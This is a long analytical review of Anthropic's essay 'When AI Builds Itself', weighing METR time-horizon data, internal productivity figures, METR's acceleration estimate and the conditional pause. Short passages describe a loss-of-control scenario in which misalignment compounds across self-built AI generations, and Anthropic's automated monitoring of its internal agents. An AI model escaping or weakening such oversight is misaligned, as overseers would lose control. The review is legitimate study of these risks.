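# Anthropic's "When AI Builds Itself": Its Evidence on Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Conditional Pause

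## What the essay argues

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on whether artificial intelligence can take over the work of building artificial intelligence. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The Anthropic Institute, a unit of the company, published the essay on 4 June 2026. Favaro and Clark use public test results and Anthropic's internal figures to argue that AI already speeds up AI development. They also write that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, and that Anthropic would expect to slow or pause its own if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

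The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". It is now usually called recursive self-improvement, a term people use loosely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that on some definitions almost any technology in history would qualify, since most technologies help to improve themselves in some way. Favaro and Clark define the term much more narrowly, as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". A company whose engineers direct an AI that writes most of their code would not qualify. They write that recursive self-improvement in this sense has not happened and is not inevitable, but could arrive before most institutions are ready.

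### Who does which work

To describe how far along AI is, Favaro and Clark divide the work of building a frontier model (one of the most capable yet built) into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next.

The essay ranks tasks in both engineering and research by how much the worker has to decide. At the lowest level, the worker carries out a task someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken button in the software. At the next, the worker is given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and has to work out the method. At the highest, the worker chooses the goal, such as what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic's employees move up these levels as they gain experience,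 and Favaro and Clark think Claude is doing the same. In engineering, they write, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In research, Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. Choosing goals remains a large weakness in both fields, and it is what separates today's systems from one that could build its successor alone.

### The public evidence

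Most of the public evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers introduced a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results, in essence:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty in human hours, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

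Favaro and Clark report that Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. They estimate that task length now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously. If this trend continues, they write, models could complete tasks of several days in 2026 and tasks of weeks in 2027.

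The four-month figure is defensible, though it depends on the year from which the trend is measured. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a larger set of tasks and got doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The same update put Sonnet 3.7's time horizon at 60 minutes, with a range of 32 to 106, rather than 90 minutes. The lower figure supports the essay's case better. With 90 minutes as the middle data point, the horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and only eightfold in the second, which looks like a slowdown. With 60 minutes, it grew 15-fold and then 12-fold.

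A more serious problem is that Favaro and Clark use the word "reliably" in the main text for the tasks that models can complete on their own, and say only in a footnote that the standard is success half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces values from METR's data file, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success (with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours) and about 70 minutes at 80%. Favaro and Clark add in the footnote that the trend looks the same at 80%, and METR agrees, but the trend only describes how fast the horizon grows. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs to know how long the horizon is, and at 80% it is about a tenth as long.

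Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model can go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. Claude's horizon crossed most of that 2-to-30-minute range between Opus 3 and Sonnet 3.7. Its early growth was therefore less impressive than the multiplier suggests, but this criticism doesn't apply to its later growth.

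The tasks also limit what the trend can show. They are self-contained and well specified, a computer can score them, and METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little context could do in two hours. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the essay, scored in that range. In the January version of the suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Real work is messier than these tasks, and the technology writer Ramez Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*) argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons there are far shorter. At 80% success, he writes, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic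 has not released comparable detail. His evidence counts against the projection of week-long tasks in 2027 more than against the claim that the horizon has grown.

Favaro and Clark also cite two benchmarks, or standard tests. In SWE-bench, a model gets a real open-source codebase and a real bug report and must write a fix that passes the project's own tests. In two years, scores rose from the low single digits to saturation, the point where a test can no longer separate good models from better ones. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later.

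SWE-bench is the weaker evidence. In February 2026, more than three months before the essay appeared, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the widely used curated version, as a measure of coding ability. Its audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the problems they kept failing had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Favaro and Clark acknowledge in a footnote that errors in benchmarks can hold scores below 100%, but they don't address prior exposure there, which makes models look better than they are. CORE-Bench is closer to the essay's subject, but reproducing a paper's finding with its code provided is still on the lowest rung of the ladder.

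### From automated labour to faster progress

Favaro and Clark raise the objection that choosing which problems to work on, which humans still do, may be the work that matters most. Their answer contains the essay's central inference, which is roughly as follows.

1. Most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.
2. AI systems are taking over this incremental work.
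3. The pace of large-scale research depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how soon the results come back.
4. So progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the work, even if people go on choosing every direction.

"When AI Builds Itself" supports the first step by noting that paradigm-shifting ideas such as the Transformer, the architecture behind current frontier models, arrive years apart. That is true, but progress can still be limited by how often such ideas arrive. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models research in which each advance within a paradigm makes the next one harder. Self-amplifying progress can then begin but die out as the paradigm nears exhaustion, though a major architectural or scientific advance can extend it. If real research behaves like that, an AI that can do the routine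 work of research but not produce major new ideas would bring a laboratory to the limits of the current paradigm sooner, and further progress would depend on someone else having the next such idea.

The inference does not depend on AI acquiring research taste, meaning judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Favaro and Clark call this the conservative reading of their evidence. If setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work and Claude does the rest, each person steers far more work than before. In their less conservative reading, AI lacks taste for a while and then picks it up, as it did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. Their evidence for this is an early internal study of how well Claude chooses the next step in an investigation. They concede that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods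 can produce such judgement.

Later evidence on taste has so far given the bolder reading little support. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some capabilities but did worse at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't rule out models developing taste later, but they show that judgement has improved more slowly than performance on tasks a computer can check.

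### Three futures

Favaro and Clark sketch three scenarios and attach a rough likelihood, in words, to each.

In one scenario, the trend stalls. The exponential curves turn out to be S-curves, perhaps because judgement cannot come from more computing power and data, or because chips and electricity run short. Favaro and Clark include this scenario for completeness but do not think it likely, since every capability they can measure has followed the same curve and they have not seen it bend. Their reasoning depends heavily on which capabilities they can measure. The easiest to measure are those with checkable answers, which current training also improves most readily.

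In another scenario, efficiency gains compound. AI does most of the development work while people set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Favaro and Clark believe we are "likely heading into this scenario".

In the last scenario, AI systems build their own successors. The pace of progress then depends on the supply of computing power or on how fast AI finds more efficient algorithms, and people move towards oversight. Such systems might solve the problem of keeping AI aligned with human intentions, or small misalignments might grow from one generation to the next until people lose control. Favaro and Clark call this future plausible if present trends continue, but give no probability. Cunningham and colleagues cite a prediction Clark made a month before the essay, which gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its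 own successor autonomously will exist by the end of 2028. The two statements are compatible if compounding gains are a stage on the way to this last scenario, but the essay does not mention that Clark thought the scenario more likely than not within three years.

### One-off and compounding speed-ups

The scenario of compounding gains comes with a brake, and Favaro and Clark name it: Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a share p of the work runs s times faster and the rest runs as before, then

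overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the whole job runs about 5.3 times faster, since 1/(0.1 + 0.09) ≈ 5.3. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the whole job could be no more than ten times faster, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before. Anthropic already saw this effect when Claude began producing more code and human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

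The formula also shows why a speed-up in research need not keep growing. A laboratory that goes from normal speed to 5.3 times normal speed could then progress at that faster but constant rate. For the gain to compound, each improvement in AI has to make the next one come sooner. Suppose each new model doubles s while p stays at 90%. Raising s from 10 to 20 increases the overall speed-up from 5.3 to 6.9, a gain of 31%. The next doubling adds 18% and the one after that 10%. The gains shrink because the work left to people takes up a growing share of the total time. To get past the ceiling, p has to rise, which means AI taking over some of the direction-setting, or people needing to do less of it for each unit of progress.

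This weakens Favaro and Clark's conservative reading, that their evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even without research taste. If setting direction is 5% of the work and doesn't get faster, research can speed up by at most 20 times. That would be an enormous change for any laboratory, but it still limits the compounding. A laboratory might get around the limit by running a thousand cheap experiments, which would make it less important to pick the right one. But experiments need computing power, and AI doesn't create more of that just by writing code faster.

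Cunningham and colleagues, economists and AI researchers led by Tom Cunningham of METR, worked out in September 2026 what compounding would take. They ask when AI progress would speed up by itself, with no growth in human labour or training compute, and call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their calibrated model it happens when the product of three quantities exceeds one:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

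They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs both roughly triple each year, so the ratio is about 1. They get about 6.5 for the last term, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

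Nobody has measured the middle term well. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported producing four times as much as they would have without AI. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on output was not clearly above zero, and a fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9% per point. They conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be strengthening, and they do not rule out that it will become self-sustaining soon.

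The conclusion depends on two uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also list a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. Using that instead of the threefold figure would lower the bar to about 7% a point, which the 9% would clear. But they also consider the fourfold uplift very likely an overestimate, and a twofold uplift would give only about 4%, below either bar. So the calculation doesn't show whether the loop is already self-sustaining. Knowing how much more research a laboratory gets done with each better model would settle the question.

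Burtsev reaches a closely related threshold in a different way. In his model, more computing power or more researchers can produce fast progress that never amplifies itself, and a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration. This matters for the essay's charts, because a steep benchmark curve is then neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of recursive feedback. His model also allows amplification while people remain in the loop, provided they evaluate and integrate AI's contributions efficiently. That helps Favaro and Clark's case, since their scenario of compounding gains then does not depend on full autonomy.

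### Gary Marcus's objection

In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the essay "to some degree" a bait and switch. He wrote that Favaro and Clark warn of losing control over AI but have shown "just faster coding — entirely under human control". He grants that the progress is real and that the argument for slowing AI research deserves consideration. But he argues that reaching artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do anything a person can do, will take new ideas and not just better-optimised code.

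Marcus disagrees with Favaro and Clark partly because they define recursive self-improvement differently. Marcus uses the term for a useful coding tool that people can leverage, and says AI has achieved it, while Favaro and Clark use it for a system that builds its successor alone, and say AI has not. They mostly agree about the present state of AI. Marcus has a strong case against any reader who takes the essay as evidence that AI already builds its successors alone, and his point about new ideas concerns the same weakness in the essay as the objection about judgement.

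He is less convincing when he treats human control as a reason to discount the speed-up, because the scenario that Favaro and Clark think most likely has people in control throughout. To support that scenario, the essay needs evidence that faster coding leads to faster progress in the models themselves, and its evidence for this is incomplete. As Tom's Hardware observed, it doesn't break down how much of the recent gain in capability comes from AI's help and how much from computing power, data and human research.

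METR later tried to estimate, from inside Anthropic, how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's findings of 5 November: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI. Staff told METR that they still worked with AI mainly as an assistant. METR stressed that the estimates are very uncertain, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. If the estimate is even roughly right, coding under human control has already done more than Marcus allowed. The estimate does not show that the gains compound, since a one-off speed-up could also double the pace.

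## What Anthropic measured inside the company

In June, five months before METR's estimate, Favaro and Clark based their argument on six measures Anthropic had taken of its own work, from how much code its engineers produce to how well Claude picks the next step in a research problem. Anthropic chose what to count in each, and Claude was also the judge in two.

### Code

Favaro and Clark report that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher figure, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only lines merged to production, and it is probably too low because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines. The remainder also includes auto-generated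 code that no person wrote.

Anthropic also counted merged lines of code per engineer per day, since a share of the code doesn't show how much total output grew. That number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The essay's introduction gives the same multiple against a 2021–2025 baseline. The two figures aren't quite consistent, because output was already rising in 2025, so including that year should raise the baseline and bring the multiple below eight. The comparison with 2024 is better because it matches the history Favaro and Clark describe.

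The two code figures provide a rough check on each other. If an engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote exactly 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers probably aren't writing more code by hand than before, and one employee quoted in the essay hadn't written any for about five months. More likely, much of the remainder is Claude's unattributed work or auto-generated code, as Favaro and Clark suspect.

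"When AI Builds Itself" calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so the time saved overstates their value to the company. Code output is also growing rapidly well outside AI laboratories. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion in 2026. A surge in code is therefore weak evidence by itself that frontier research is speeding up.

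The essay's evidence on code quality is mostly staff opinion. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. The one firmer figure comes from an automated Claude reviewer that Anthropic ran over past changes to its code. Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Favaro and Clark don't report how many false alarms it would have raised, which matters because human review is already a bottleneck.

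### How much faster staff think they work

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Unlike the line count, this question leaves out work that people took on only because Claude made it easy. Favaro and Clark expect the true uplift was somewhat lower. They cite section 2.3.5 of the Claude Opus 4.7 system card (the technical document published with that model) for the method, and METR's research on how badly developers judge their own uplift.

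METR had studied that problem in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025, and Marcus (2025) quotes the results in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*. Experienced open-source developers completed 245 tasks in projects they had worked on for nearly five years on average. They expected AI tools to speed them up by 24% and afterwards believed the tools had sped them up by 20%, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. METR told Marcus it wanted to know how close AI was to automating a research engineer's job at an AI laboratory, and had noticed that people often proposed simply asking the laboratories' staff.

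The developers in the trial overestimated their own speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers made the same error, a reported fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. This is only an illustration, because the trial tested much weaker tools with people who knew their code unusually well, and nobody knows whether the error stays constant as models improve.

METR began a follow-up and concluded that the slowdown had probably become a speedup by early 2026. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes METR as saying the data were "only very weak evidence" for the size of that speedup. By then, AI tools had made the experiment difficult to run. According to METR (2026), some developers were less likely to finish tasks when the rules barred them from using AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an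 agent ran, so they struggled to report how long a task had taken. METR called its central estimate "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect. There is therefore good evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up, but no good recent measurement of the actual effect.

METR has also criticised a different Anthropic staff survey, the one behind the company's February 2026 Risk Report. METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in later, informal Slack polls, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. That was double what staff had claimed for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before.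 Infobae reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence too, because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain does not equal the company's. METR's own estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving was about a sixth of the 12-fold figure.

### Sessions and a set task

For its third measure, Anthropic had a Claude model read Claude Code sessions and mark each one a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Anthropic reports a success rate of 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. One such task was to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and in about two hours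 Claude found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. Favaro and Clark estimate that a person would have needed two to three days.

Claude graded Claude's work, and it may well have missed mistakes that the user didn't notice during the session. Favaro and Clark don't report how often people grading the same sessions agreed with it. Staff also chose the tasks. Engineers may have learned which problems suit Claude and how to describe them, which would raise the success rate without any change in the model. These effects probably don't explain the whole 50-point rise, but the 76% figure is less reliable than the upward trend.

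The next measure has a fixed task and an objective score. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up.

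Successive speed-ups multiply, so two fourfold improvements in a row give a 16-fold speed-up and three give a 64-fold one. Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up is therefore equivalent to nearly three of the researcher's fourfold improvements, not 13. That is still a large lead. But Favaro and Clark warn in a footnote that the size of the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a real training speed-up. A laboratory has presumably already removed most of the easy inefficiencies from its own training code, where a fiftyfold gain would cut the cost of a training run by 98%. The test is good evidence that Claude has become much better at optimising code towards a target someone else has set, which is the middle rung on the essay's ladder of tasks.

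### The weak-to-strong project

In April 2026 Anthropic published what Favaro and Clark call the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. Claude worked on the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers care about this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the weaker model stands in for those people.

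Anthropic scored the work by how much of a performance gap it closed. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Then

gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Anthropic reports that two human researchers took roughly a week to recover about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the ceiling. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another, recovered 97%. If the weak model got 60% of answers right and the ceiling were 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would bring the strong model to 64.6%, and recovering 97% would bring it to 79.4%.

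The agents spent 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. This suggests that, at least on a problem like this one, a laboratory can now buy a lot of competent experimentation for less than the cost of hiring someone. The comparison doesn't establish that an hour of Claude's research is worth more than an hour of a person's, because two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours between them, about a tenth of the agents' time.

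It is harder to say how many research problems are like this one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so the agents had a score to improve. Good research often starts without such a score, and finding one is part of the work. The agents' result also "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", Favaro and Clark write, possibly because hundreds of hours of testing ideas against one score tend to find methods that suit that particular set-up. The agents' near-perfect score on the test problem is weaker evidence that AI can build better AI than a method Anthropic could simply apply to its production models would be.

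### Choosing the next step

The sixth measure comes closest to measuring research taste. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, and found 129 moments where the researcher had gone down an unproductive path before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

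Favaro and Clark say they chose these moments because the human's decision had room for improvement, so winning most of them doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. A footnote reports that on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The two results can be combined. Let q be the share of moments in ordinary research where the person is about to go astray. If a model wins 64% of those and 20% of the rest, it wins most comparisons overall only when

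0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) > 0.5

which requires q to be above about 68%. Researchers would have to be heading the wrong way at more than two decisions in three. If they went wrong half the time, the model would win 42% of comparisons. This is an illustration and not a measurement, since the 20% is for the models in general and Mythos Preview may have done better. The samples are also small. With 129 moments, the 64% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and that alone moves the break-even point anywhere between 58% and 83%.

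The test is more useful for comparing models, because they all faced the same moments. The gain from 51% to 64% is probably real, though modest. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had the outcome of the researcher's choice and could only estimate where Claude's would have led. It may therefore have favoured suggestions that sounded sensible in hindsight. A working researcher also doesn't know which moments are the bad ones, so an assistant with good taste would have to recognise them to avoid talking people out of sound decisions.

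### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic replaced these measures with a single one, the R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that at AL3, AI collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above, but found no area at AL5.

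The scale fits the essay's ladder well, with AL4 roughly at the middle rung. An AL5 system would identify a problem on its own, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy the solution. Recursive self-improvement, as Favaro and Clark use the term, would require AL5 across the whole job of making a model, and by Anthropic's own count the share of that work done at AL5 is still zero.

Anthropic built the index from Slack and other work records and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic also wants other laboratories to publish comparable figures. Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much the work matters, since Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while people keep the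 ones that decide whether a model succeeds.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The first prediction follows if the trend continues, but the second requires AL5 to rise from nothing, and growth in supervised work is at best indirect evidence that it will.

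The same release describes how Anthropic supervises its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

### METR's assessment

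The measures so far describe how much work Claude does or how well it does it. METR's November study estimated how fast the models were improving, which is much closer to what the essay needs to establish. Because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, the main public evidence for a doubled pace is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of how this version differs from Epoch's, but his best guess is that it contains more coding and agent tasks.

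METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because METR could include newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. thezvi argues that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the internal models rule this out.

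The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the trend. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times is a judgement that allows for other problems. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration might exist only on well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and not on messier ones. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look fast. METR thinks the estimate could also be too low, if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

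The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not produce the acceleration. It is much less certain of its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so crediting AI with 80% of the whole year's extra progress would overstate its role. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

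METR saw data behind several of the essay's measures. According to the extracts that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic gave it lines of code and pull requests (proposed code changes), staff surveys by team and internal documents on autonomous research, and METR held about 15 interviews. But METR's published key findings give no independent value for the 80% share or the eightfold output, and no outside group appears to have repeated the session ratings, the training-code test, the weak-to-strong project or the next-step test. Outsiders have examined the acceleration of the index more closely than any other figure, but Favaro and Clark didn't use it.

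Readers can't check METR's work because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

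There is some reason to want outside checks on Anthropic's figures, because METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way. For the review, Anthropic shared a private version of the Risk Report it had published in August. In the public version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. A factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy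 uses a doubling to define its AI R&D threshold.

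## The conditional pause and what followed

Favaro and Clark don't mention that threshold, though they could have tied a pause to it. They say that slowing AI development would probably be good if anyone could do it effectively, but they describe what Anthropic itself would do in only one sentence. If systems for verifying a slowdown existed, they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

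### What Anthropic committed itself to

The verification systems have to exist before a pause or slowdown. They would have to let developers check that others around the world had stopped or slowed, and keep a bad actor from using the slowdown to get ahead in secret. The second task is harder, because the bad actor might be a laboratory that never joined the agreement and doesn't admit to training frontier models.

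Other developers then have to stop or slow down too. Favaro and Clark don't say how close to the frontier a developer must be to count, or whether one holdout would free Anthropic to carry on. If a Chinese laboratory some months behind the leaders counts, Anthropic's pause depends on the Chinese government. Otherwise, a few American companies could meet the condition among themselves. Favaro and Clark write that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries, which suggests that the condition covers more than American companies.

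Anthropic says only that it "expects" it would act if both conditions were met. Because this is a prediction about its own behaviour, Anthropic wouldn't be breaking a promise if it didn't act. The wording also allows anything from a slight slowdown to a complete stop, for any length of time.

Favaro and Clark use firmer language about preparation, saying that the Anthropic Institute "will" do research and help build the systems that a credible slowdown needs. It will also organise conversations with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies "in the coming months", and publish the results. These commitments don't depend on what rivals do, so outsiders can hold Anthropic to them, although the verification research has no deadline.

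Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they specify none of these. They say that Anthropic would probably join a pause, but by their own standard they haven't proposed one, because somebody still has to design it.

Much of the coverage missed that the pause was conditional. In the headline of *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic urges "a global pause on development", though the article's text gives the conditions. Semafor wrote that Anthropic had "called for a slowdown".

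Some critics wanted Anthropic to go further. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* describes the company's language on pausing as deliberately vague and warns readers not to count it as a win. ControlAI also cites a television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Clark whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow or pause. Clark began by saying that Anthropic would keep building. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the piece pointed out that Clark went on to say he has a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and might one day want one. Clark's full answer matches the essay. Anthropic wants the industry to be able to slow or pause, but hasn't said that it wants this to happen now.

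### Why verification is hard

Favaro and Clark give three reasons why an AI pause is harder to police than most arms control. Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Their inputs are also general-purpose. The same chips serve ordinary customers, so an inspector who finds a building full of them can't conclude much. And a developer that secretly continues while the others pause could take the lead.

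A simple calculation illustrates how much the last point matters. Suppose a laboratory gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 5 if someone catches it, and let d be the probability of detection. Cheating then pays on average when

10(1 − d) − 5d > 0

which means whenever d is below two-thirds. Inspectors would have to catch more than two cheats in three to deter cheating. If inheriting the lead were worth 100 and the penalty stayed at 5, they would have to catch more than 95%. A heavier penalty would lower the bar, but somebody would need the power to impose it on a laboratory in another country.

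Detecting cheating is also the lower of the essay's two standards. An inspector can detect a violation by finding a hidden training run, but failing to find one isn't enough to verify that a laboratory has stopped. A slowdown is even harder to verify because the inspector has to measure the laboratory's pace. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace was very uncertain even with the company's cooperation. An estimate that rough could fail to show that a laboratory had broken a promise to slow down by a quarter.

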